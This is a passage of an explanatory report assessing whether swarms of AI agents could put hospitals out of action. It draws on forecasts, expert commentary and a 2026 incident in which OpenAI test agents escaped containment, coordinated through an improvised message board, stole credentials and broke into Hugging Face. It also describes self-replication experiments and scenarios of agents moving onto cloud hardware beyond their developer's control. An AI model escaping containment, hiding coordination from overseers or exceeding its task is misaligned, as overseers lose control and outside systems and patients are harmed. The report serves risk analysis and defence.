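# AI Agent Swarms and Attacks on Hospitals: Pathways and Near-Term Feasibility

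## AI agent swarms and hospital computer systems

Attacks on hospital computers are an old worry, but the possibility that a group of AI agents could put hospitals out of action became prominent only in 2026. In July of that year, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in this, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) listed hospitals among the institutions that could face greater risk as models improve. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

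Amodei's forecast was about the internet as a whole. Whether a similar forecast would hold for hospitals depends on what a swarm can do that older attack tools cannot, and on how hospitals run.

### Agents, swarms and botnets

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and waits, an agent takes an action, reads the result and chooses its next action, sometimes for days, until it finishes or somebody stops it. An agent swarm is many AI agents that share information and divide work toward a common goal. *What is an "AI swarm"*, from CBS News, defines the term similarly and quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, who says a swarm "leaves notes for the next agent" and changes its approach when one route fails. OpenAI uses the term "agent collective".

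A swarm is not harmful by definition. CBS News gives the example of a hospital that could use one to retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. AI companies also build the ability to run swarms into their models. OpenAI says its frontier models can launch a small number of subagents, hand them parts of a task and exchange information with them through a collaboration tool that the company provides. A helpful team like this works on a task that someone assigned and communicates over a channel that people can read.

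The exchange of information also separates a swarm from one agent run many times in parallel. A company testing a model may run hundreds of copies on hundreds of problems, and if the copies cannot communicate, none can use another's discoveries. OpenAI had meant to keep the copies from communicating in most of its tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal software store into a message board, which let them "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations".

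By the same test, some operations that look like swarms do not qualify. The Cybernews article *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes a campaign, uncovered by the security company Acronis, in which one person ran twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including emergency services. Some agents wrote code, others scanned websites, and another group carried out the attacks. The agents never interacted. The operator coordinated their work, which presumably limited the campaign's pace to what one person could oversee.

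A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under remote control, and it need not involve any AI. Its classic use is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond. The US health department's guidebook chapter on computer outages, ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures/Cyber Incidents*, warns that such a flood can overwhelm a hospital's phones and internet connection. Botnets are cheap because somebody else owns the machines. Lee told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that AI agent swarms have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" because they need models and computing power. Either a commercial developer can watch the activity and cut it off, Lee said, or the attacker must pay for the computing to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download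 and run without its developer's monitoring.

Control over AI swarms is incomplete. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (IBTimes UK) reports that Amazon's threat researchers recorded AI agents searching for other people's credentials to commercial models, and that attackers used stolen credentials to pay for further searches. A swarm could also build a botnet, as Amodei feared, which may be why journalists confuse "swarm" with "botnet". *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Gulf News), for example, describes a botnet as a network of AI bots.

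### Swarms with and without an attacker behind them

A swarm may be doing what a hostile operator wants, or acting in ways that a well-meaning operator did not intend. In one case of the first kind, an attacker used a pair of agents against at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina, according to *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, an article on the Russian-language site kv.by that summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike. One agent chose each step from a plan the attacker had written beforehand, and the other carried it out. The attacker obtained login credentials and, from at least one victim, medical records. Two agents are a very small swarm, and stealing records does not stop a hospital from operating.

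No attacker directed the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards and asked them to solve security puzzles, and they searched other companies' machines for the answers. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax containment. His explanation is a fair reason to avoid the word "rogue", which suggests that the agents had a purpose of their own.

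For a hospital, a swarm acting outside its operator's intent differs from one directed by an attacker mainly in motive. The first has no particular reason to target a hospital and would reach one only if the hospital's systems lay on the way to some other goal. The second serves the attacker's aims, and extortionists have long had reasons to attack hospitals. In its technical report, OpenAI predicts that attackers will deliberately adopt agent collectives and calls this a "credible near-term threat" for enterprises. The company is extrapolating from one incident at OpenAI, though it knows that incident better than anyone.

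### What numbers add

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, start from existing attacks that rely on large numbers. A denial-of-service attack uses thousands of weak machines at once to overwhelm a defender who assumes that any one attacker has limited bandwidth. Groups of bots or people on social media also act together to bury content they dislike. Hammond and colleagues argue that botnets adapt slowly because their strategies are static, while human hacking teams can move only as fast as people can coordinate. AI agents that learn and reason could overcome both limits by splitting up a task, trying many approaches in parallel and revising the plan as results come in. Agents that each have little access might also piece together sensitive information that none of them could get alone, and defenders would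 have to watch many actors instead of one.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish swarm attacks from heterogeneous attacks, which gain from combining different abilities and depend little on the number of agents. Their evidence for heterogeneous attacks is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer constraints. On one task, producing insecure code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment used only two models, and a researcher divided the work between them, so the result supports the claim about mixed abilities but is weak evidence about swarms. For swarms, Hammond and colleagues argue by analogy with botnets, and suggest with suitable caution that agents that adapt and collaborate "may amplify the potency" of such attacks.

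### What a hospital runs on

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's data or systems so that the attacker can demand payment. Attackers can disrupt hospitals with it without using AI. WannaCry infected more than 80 hospitals in the UK's National Health Service in 2017, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) gives an inside account of the attack on Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed hospital in Israel. On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked staff out of the hospital's main platforms and about 100 specialised systems. Doctors and nurses did not know which patients were on their wards or who was due for an appointment.

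The electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's central computer system. It holds patients' histories, orders, results and medication lists, and ASPR TRACIE notes that it almost always connects to laboratory, radiology, pharmacy, ordering and billing systems. Because of these connections, a failure in one system can bring down others or leave them running without the inputs they need. For example, many laboratory analysers require staff to log in through the hospital's central directory of users, so an undamaged analyser can be unusable while the directory is down.

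*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 published studies of such attacks and 184 Reddit posts. It covers departments that an account of one hospital leaves out.

| System | What stops when it fails | What staff fall back on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR | View of past history, allergies, current orders | Paper charts, typed forms, records that patients bring | Abbou and colleagues; Straw and colleagues |
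| Laboratory and blood bank | Delivery of results; check on a patient's recorded blood type | Critical tests only, handwritten labels, results by phone; very few transfusions | Abbou and colleagues |
| Imaging archive | Comparison with old scans; remote reading of new ones | Selected scans only, smartphone photographs of the images | Abbou and colleagues |
| Medication dispensing and infusion pumps | Electronic drug orders, preset drip rates | Handwritten orders, drip rates worked out by hand | ASPR TRACIE; Straw and colleagues |
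| Connected devices | Patient and fetal monitoring, radiotherapy machines, call alarms | Transfers to other hospitals; bells and whistles for patients to call a nurse | Straw and colleagues |
| Building systems | Door access, paging, networked fridges, specimen tubes, air conditioning | Runners, handheld radios | Straw and colleagues; ASPR TRACIE |

The evidence is weaker toward the bottom of the table. Much of what Straw and colleagues found about doors, fridges and call alarms comes from the Reddit posts, which clinicians on the team read for relevance but could not check against hospital records.

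A hospital also depends on computers it does not own. Outside companies process its insurance claims, test its blood samples and supply its software, and a failure at a shared supplier, one that many hospitals rely on, can disrupt them all at once. This can happen without an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks around the world, according to Gulf News. Within the hospital, kitchens, purchasing and finance run on the same networks as the wards. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Downtime Toolkit* describes this dependence as reaching nearly every part of daily operations.

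### Working on paper

Downtime procedures are the paper-based routines a hospital uses when its computers are unavailable. In the version that ASPR TRACIE recommends, IT staff announce which systems are down and for how long, and wards open boxes of forms prepared for each department, including pre-printed order sheets that replace the prompts doctors normally see on screen. Most EHRs keep a mirror copy that staff can consult to see records as they stood when the system failed. The copy becomes less useful by the hour, so if the outage looks likely to last six hours or more, the care team should copy the key facts to paper. Some hospitals keep a few laptops permanently off the network, and some print a patient list every morning. Runners carry results, scribes handle the writing, and the hospital calls in extra nurses. It may also turn to ambulance diversion, sending ambulances to other hospitals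 because it cannot take more patients.

These contingency plans suit an outage of a few hours better than an attack. They often assume that at least a read-only copy of the record will survive, but an attacker may lock that too. A growing number of clinicians have never worked on paper. The guidebook calls for enough forms on hand to cover the first 48 hours, but Hillel Yaffe restored its laboratory system in the first week after the attack, admissions and imaging in the second, the EHR in the fourth, and email only after eight weeks. Its IT staff and government experts had chosen to build a new network and scan each database before connecting it. This careful rebuilding contributed more to the length of the outage, and the resulting delays to treatment, than the speed of the attack did, so faster attackers alone would not make such an outage longer.

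### From entry to effect

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network and what the intruder does inside it. It usually has four stages. The intruder first gets in, perhaps through an email attachment or a stolen password, and then explores the network to learn what machines and accounts it contains. Next, the intruder gains wider access, typically by acquiring an administrator's powers. The last stage is the harm itself, which may be theft, encryption or damage. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a 2020 attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center that began when an employee on holiday opened a personal email on a work laptop and later connected the laptop to the hospital network. The hospital's response caused part of the disruption. When its IT staff recognised the attack, they shut down the internet connection and the medical record for the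 entire network, which also disabled phones, pharmacy and imaging.

### What a feasibility judgement weighs

Commenting on Amodei's forecast, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the useful question is what "take over" means operationally. "Out of action" also needs defining, since it could mean that one hospital works on paper for a day or that a region's hospitals do so for a month. The likelihood of either depends on capability, access, intent and defence.

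Capability is what agents can do at each stage of an intrusion without human help, together with the computing they can afford. According to IBTimes UK, an FBI advisory of 13 November 2026 describes a tool that turns an operator's instructions into tasks for several AI agents, and some of the intrusions in the advisory went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Access is a way into a particular hospital, or into a supplier that serves many. The advisory is less alarming on access, since it lists healthcare among the sectors under attack but identifies no hospital that the tool's users had breached.

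Attackers use the same access differently depending on their intent. An attacker who wants records does best to stay undetected, while one who wants a ransom gains from disruption. Straw and colleagues describe a shift among attackers from data theft toward deliberate denial of care. The first defence is the safeguards on the AI model, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules a developer uses to limit harmful use. The second is the security of the hospital's network, above all segmentation, which divides the network so that entry to one part does not give entry to the rest. The last is a supply of paper forms for when computers are down, but ASPR TRACIE warns that many hospitals do not prepare adequately to use them.

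## The case that a disruptive attack could come soon

People who expect AI agents to cause serious disruption soon base their case mainly on capability. They think agents can already do most of the work of an intrusion, and that attackers or further AI progress will supply the rest. Few of them discuss hospitals. They write about the internet, critical infrastructure or large companies, so any conclusion about hospitals depends on how far their claims apply there.

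### Amodei's forecast

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for asking AI companies to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He granted that the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that such a swarm might seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet in as little as 6 to 12 months, and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

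Amodei's forecast concerns what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027. He attached no probability to a takeover, and he assumed that capabilities would keep rising quickly while misalignment stayed roughly the same. Some reporting made the forecast sound firmer. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the passage accurately but opens with a takeover "within half a year", the near end of Amodei's range.

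The evidence for the assumption about misalignment is mixed. Amodei noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. Franzen describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and left roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki to trade answers. But OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of security test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A swarm of the kind Amodei feared is therefore more likely to come from an unreleased model in a laboratory than from a product on sale.

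Amodei did not mention hospitals in this passage. A botnet that took over the internet would presumably infect hospitals' computers too, but the effect on patients is less clear. Hijacked machines are useful to an attacker only while they keep running, so a hospital might keep working with infected computers. Disruption could come from the botnet's traffic, from a later decision to do damage, or from the hospital's own attempt to clean its network, as at the University of Vermont Medical Center. Three months before the forecast, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. The US government counts healthcare as critical infrastructure, so the warning covers hospitals indirectly.

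On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its summary of his September essay includes the plan for slowing down but omits the botnet. He now argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI developers. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack, for example, depends on what safeguards its developer installs and how it tests them. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises the five principles that he wants in law: risk assessments, independent testing with the power to block a model, outside evaluators inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor, and a power to stop models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards. None of the five is about hospitals or any other kind of target, so they would protect a hospital only by limiting which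 models attackers can use.

### Whether a swarm could keep itself running

Much of the technical criticism of the forecast concerned computing power. In an Associated Press story that Gulf News published as *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely any time soon. He said the smartest models need massive data centres just to run, and few places in the world could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University added that the internet's diversity is a defence, since its millions of routers come from different makers and run different operating systems, so an attacker would have no single system to compromise.

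Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, describes a scenario in which a swarm would not need its own data centre because it would use other people's. An agent that bends the rules to reach its goal contacts a cloud computing provider and starts running on hardware outside its developer's control. It either pays for the service or runs on the account of a paying customer who does not know it is there. The developer can then no longer switch it off, and the agent can spread by hacking more hardware or by getting hold of money such as Bitcoin. Aguirre described this to the Associated Press as something that could happen and gave no example of an agent doing all of it. Part of the scenario has support, since Amazon's researchers have recorded agents searching for other people's credentials to commercial models.

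On 12 October Anthropic published experiments that bear on Thickstun's objection. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), the company tested medium-sized models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a model with fewer of them needs less hardware. The models could perform many of the individual tasks that self-replication requires but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did replicate across a simplified test network, and Anthropic suggested that they could pool the computing power of cheap hijacked devices. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) adds the company's projection that small models could have the necessary capabilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

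Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and he criticized the post for "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried. He thought an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, might improvise new ways into devices as it spread. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Geo News that the scenario was reasonable to consider but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

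Anthropic's experiments weaken Thickstun's objection but do not remove it. The models that fit on ordinary devices are small, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face relied mainly on a highly capable research model. Amodei's forecast depends on a single system that is both highly capable and able to fit on ordinary devices, and so far the evidence for each property comes from a different kind of model.

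The dispute matters less for a hospital than for the internet. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could happen on a bigger scale and that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". An attacker who rents or steals enough computing power to run a few dozen agents doesn't need agents that copy themselves.

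### Attackers without human limits

OpenAI's August 2026 report warns that agent collectives are a near-term threat to enterprises. This warning is narrower than Amodei's forecast and applies more directly to hospitals, since a hospital group is a large organisation with a complicated network. Like Hammond and colleagues, OpenAI starts from the limits of human attackers, who can follow only a few leads at once and usually take the stages of an intrusion in order. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation needs "continuous human direction" or has these limits.

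Agents can pursue many routes into a network in parallel, so a failed attempt sets the attacker back little. They can also persist and carry what they learn from one task to the next. When one agent finds something useful, the others can build on it. At Hugging Face, for example, one agent found 14 users' credentials and posted them where the rest could read them. OpenAI adds that agents can combine weaknesses that look harmless when a security team assesses them one by one. A forgotten account, an overly broad permission and an outdated program might each be rated a minor problem but together give an intruder a way in.

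The main effect on defenders would be less time to fix security gaps. Ordinary network changes accidentally open such gaps, and OpenAI expects attackers with agent collectives to find and use them rapidly. Gulf News reports that patching software and building defences can take years at hospitals, schools and water treatment systems. If agents find a gap within hours while the repair still takes months, a hospital is exposed for more of the time, even if it has no new gaps.

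OpenAI also predicts that attackers will "refine and distill" agent collectives, which probably means training smaller, cheaper models to imitate what the strongest ones do. It expects the results to be more sophisticated than the July attack. OpenAI based its account of shared discoveries on records of what its agents did, but it has no comparable records to support this prediction about other attackers, and it gives no date. It also says that collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that segmentation, strong authentication and tight limits on what each account can do remain as vital as ever.

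Matt Chessen, who works on the geopolitics of advanced AI at the research organisation RAND, told CBS News that swarms can already do more than people can monitor or assess. OpenAI's record partly supports him. The company noticed suspicious activity six days after its agents had finished their break-in at Hugging Face. But a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, before the break-in. The staff who investigated found the agents using an improvised message board and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In that case the monitoring worked but people misjudged what it showed them, a problem that better rules could correct.

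Chessen's point also applies more to escaped swarms than to swarms that attackers send. An attacker does not want anyone else supervising the agents, and the hospital has to detect them on its own network without seeing their reasoning or messages.

### The 2025 argument about military agents

A year before the Hugging Face incident, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argued in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a fully autonomous cyberweapon was technically feasible. They looked for examples of AI carrying out each of the seven stages of an attack in the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

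| Stage | What the attacker does | Examples that Dubber and Lazar offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collects information about the target | State hackers who use language models to translate documents and outline networks |
| Weaponisation | Prepares an attack that suits the target's weaknesses | Research tools that write attack code |
| Delivery | Gets the attack to the target | Fraudulent emails written by language models |
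| Exploitation | Breaks in and gains wider powers | Research agents, and hackers who ask chatbots for instructions |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | Russian hackers who write custom malware with AI |
| Command and control | Communicates with the machines under attack | A researchers' proof of concept |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, disrupts or moves further into the network | Agents that win hacking contests, and military planning software |

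Dubber and Lazar conclude that specialised AI tools can complete every stage except the last independently or nearly so, and that the remaining challenge is "systems integration rather than fundamental capability". Some of their examples show less autonomy than this. When a hacker asks a chatbot for instructions and then carries them out, the stage still depends on the hacker.

Integration means joining the separate tools into a system that needs only a goal. They imagine an "operations module" that plans the attack, passes tasks to modules for searching, coding and communicating, and revises the plan as results come in. They say a reliable version is technically possible but does not yet exist. Reliability is hard to achieve because the chance of failure grows with each stage. If each of seven stages succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, all seven would succeed only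 about one time in five. An agent that can notice a failure and try again does much better, which is why progress on long tasks matters so much to their argument. OpenAI's agents showed part of this ability in the July 2026 incident, when they found weaknesses, broke in, widened their access and reached their goal without a person directing the steps.

The two also explain why states would want such weapons. Governments already coerce one another by threatening to damage electricity, fuel and water supplies. An automated weapon could also retaliate after its owner had lost contact with the internet, which would appeal to small powers that cannot afford nuclear arms. Rivalry then pushes states to field these agents before fully testing them. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme that aims to build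 agents that move through networks on their own and "neutralize" targets. The documents are good evidence that the US wants such agents, but the programme is at an early stage and they provide no evidence that it has them.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. They argue that network traffic follows precise published rules, so an agent online faces less confusion than a robot on a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. These cases show that crude software can spread widely, but they are weak evidence about whether an agent could run a long and delicate operation. The hundreds of billions of dollars in Amodei's forecast would be more than ten times the damage from both programs together.

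They concede that a model spread over many distant machines would run slowly and have poor connections. They expect a version that can copy itself and repair its own network to come a few years after the capabilities of 2025, particularly if a well-resourced state pursues it. They do not name hospitals as targets, though an attack that cut off power or water would affect hospitals indirectly.

### Who makes the case, and the criticism they drew

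Amodei leads Anthropic, which sells AI and was preparing to sell shares when he made his forecast. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before his sequel appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* notes that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that readings of the September essay ranged from a "marketing ploy" before the share sale to a proposal that was nowhere near enough. China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

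The most specific complaint is in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In his sequel, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its prospectus, and that no outsider can check either date. The author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

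Other critics thought Amodei was too mild. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can build AI safely. These critics reject his remedy but share his view of the danger, so their criticism gives no reason to doubt the forecast.

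OpenAI also has an interest in how the July incident is described, since calling it a turning point in cybersecurity reflects better on the company than calling it the failure of a badly secured laboratory. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the incident was an example of negligence. OpenAI sells AI, so it could also profit from the "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes" that it recommends. *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues more generally that the companies building these systems retain considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny.

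Aguirre's institute also has an interest in raising alarm, because it campaigns on AI risk. Chessen, Dubber and Lazar have no AI product to sell, and their claims are close enough to OpenAI's that commercial motive cannot explain the whole case. That motive is still a reason to discount Anthropic's and OpenAI's predicted dates and damage estimates more than their records of what agents did.

### From agents to hospitals, step by step

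None of these people makes the full argument that today's agents could lead to an attack that leaves a hospital unable to treat patients, but their statements can be combined into one with six premises and a conclusion.

1. AI agents can carry out an intrusion with little human direction. The evidence for this is good, because OpenAI's agents did it against the working systems of another company. They were looking for test answers, however, and had no reason to disable anything.

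2. Agents that share discoveries achieve more than the same agents working alone. Here the evidence is mixed. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents at OpenAI succeeding with techniques that others had posted, but also reports Anthropic's finding that swarms and single agents discover similar numbers of software flaws for the same amount of computation. A swarm may mainly save time, which would still matter to a hospital that patches slowly.

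3. Somebody who wants to disrupt hospitals will obtain such agents. This is an extrapolation with some support. Attackers have already used a pair of agents against medical organisations in Argentina, and the US Army's plans show that states want more. OpenAI's forecast that criminals will run large collectives goes well beyond either. An escaped swarm is a less likely culprit, since Aguirre himself told Gulf News that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital. Extortion or geopolitics would supply the motive.

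4. The attacker can find enough computing power and keep it. For a takeover of the internet, this is extrapolation from Anthropic's simplified test network. For an attack on one hospital, ordinary rented or stolen computing may be enough. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas told CBS News that criminals lack sufficient dedicated computing for now, which suggests that cost will limit the number of simultaneous attacks.

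5. Hospitals will not close their gaps as fast as agents find them. Slow patching is an observed fact. That it will stay slow is a guess, because defenders can use agents too, and Amodei counts AI among the best tools for defending against AI.

6. An intruder who gets in can stop a hospital from working normally. This rests on the firmest evidence of all. Ransomware did it at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center for weeks, with no AI involved.

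7. Therefore a swarm could put hospitals out of action within the next few years.

Concluding that an attack could soon disrupt one hospital takes little extrapolation, because criminals have already done this without agents. Concluding the same for a whole region takes much more. The attacker would have to get into a shared supplier, or into many separate networks at about the same time, and would need enough computing power and coordination to cause damage before defenders reacted. The timing is the least certain part. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months assumes that capabilities keep rising at the pace of summer 2026, and it covers what a swarm could do, not a particular attacker or an attack on a hospital.

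## The case that AI speeds up familiar attacks more than it changes them

Many network security professionals agree that AI agents can break into computers but don't expect a new kind of attack. They think agents get in through the same weak points that criminals have used for years, and that a person still sends them. Several of them said this in early July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They were commenting on JadePuffer, an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig said an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

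### Fast but noisy

In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos says that AI "doesn't fundamentally change attacker behavior" but has a big effect on speed and scale. Agents try things, fail and try again, which makes their attacks "noisy, but fast". Each failure leaves a trace, so an agent can be easier to detect than an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and passes for a nurse. Wisniewski says the noise only helps if somebody can act on the alarm at any hour.

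OpenAI's agents were noisy. On 4 July they used the company's internal software store so heavily that it stopped working, and staff investigating the failure found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI cut off that access, added restrictions and restarted the tests on 7 July. Four days later its agents were inside Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face strengthened its alerts only after the break-in, and a serious warning now reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Both companies employ security specialists, but a small hospital may have nobody on duty to receive such a warning.

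Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET argues in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) that OpenAI's own timeline shows the July attack was also slower than its reputation suggests. The agents first tried to get around their restrictions on 8 May, two months before they reached Hugging Face, but they spent most of that time finding a reliable way out of OpenAI's test environment. Once they had one, on 8 July, they finished the attack within five days.

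People who expect serious disruption reply that speed and scale themselves change the threat. A defender has to notice and stop an intruder before the damage begins. A hospital that needs two days to react can stop an attack that takes two weeks, but not one that takes three hours. Some of the intruders in the FBI's November advisory gained privileged access in less than three hours. The same kinds of defence still apply, but the hospital needs to react much faster than many hospitals can.

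### Old weaknesses

John Bambenek, who runs a security consultancy, told TechTarget that the key detail of JadePuffer was that it exploited an already known flaw. He said AI may make attacks faster, but it is only exposing that "much of our tech stack has always been waiting to be owned", meaning taken over. Part of the July incident fits this description. OpenAI's agents used credentials for four accounts on four outside services, and Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said of several of these cases that "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. If agents mostly get in through weaknesses like these, ordinary maintenance will work as well against them as it does against human attackers.

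Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, agrees that none of JadePuffer's techniques was new, but he thinks this makes the danger greater. He writes that agents make it "effectively free" to try every flaw ever published, so neglected systems become more exposed. A human attacker has limited hours and will skip a hospital that looks like too much work for too little money, but an agent that costs almost nothing to run has less reason to skip it.

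Bambenek's point also fits JadePuffer better than it fits the July incident. In July, OpenAI's agents found and used zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about and so could not have patched beforehand. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* notes that the victim, Hugging Face, is worth $4.5 billion and has a dedicated cybersecurity team, and that a less well-resourced organisation might have fared much worse. Many hospitals have fewer resources than Hugging Face.

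### What criminals were doing with AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, provide the best data for the sceptical view. They looked for signs of AI use in a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They considered two possible outcomes. In the milder one, which they call vibercrime, coding assistants make it easier for beginners to start but don't change the business of cybercrime. In the more disruptive one, the "stand-alone complex", one person could buy software that does the work of a whole gang.

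They found effects close to the milder outcome, and in some respects smaller. AI made the most difference in areas that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. Skilled criminals used it for routine programming. Beginners got little out of it because ready-made attack scripts already did what they wanted. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that the safeguards on commercial models were working.

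Their explanation is that the criminal market already has enough tools. Specialists sell access to networks and rent out botnets to buyers with little technical skill. One of the main obstacles to growth is administration, including dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into cash. These tasks limit how much criminals gain from breaking in faster. If an extortion gang spends half its time breaking in and half negotiating and collecting payment, agents that cut the break-in time to zero would let it handle at most twice as many victims. The limit disappears if agents take over these tasks too, and logistics is one of the areas where Hughes and colleagues saw AI making the most difference.

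The study has two weaknesses as evidence about hospitals. It leaves out organised crime groups and states, which have the most resources for a long and disruptive attack, and it dates from March 2026. Hughes and colleagues wrote that scenarios in which AI breaks out of containment and takes control of outside systems "seem to be science fiction", but OpenAI's agents did much of this four months later. The packaged gang also looks closer, given the multi-agent tool in the FBI's advisory. Hughes and colleagues did allow that more automation of this kind could bring something close to a step-change.

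### The person who sends the agent

Juraj Janosik, who heads AI work at ESET, told Hindustan Times that there was no evidence that the agent in JadePuffer had chosen its target or started the operation on its own. A human most likely made those decisions. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel objects that Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator, but other reports began to use it for the software, which draws attention away from people whom the law can hold responsible. The distinction matters to hospitals because arrests and sanctions can deter the people behind an attack but not an AI model.

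But Walton also thought the operator looked unskilled. If an amateur can get that far, more people could become attackers, and Hindustan Times expects more attacks for this reason. One case in July does not overturn what Hughes and colleagues found across millions of posts, but it is more recent and involved an agent, while much of the AI use in their study involved chatbots and coding assistants. An amateur may even do a hospital more harm than a professional, because the amateur's agent may destroy locked data by mistake, while a professional who wants to be paid has a reason to keep it recoverable.

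Janosik's argument is harder to apply to the July incident, because people set the goal but the agents chose Hugging Face as the victim.

### Negligence and the word "rogue"

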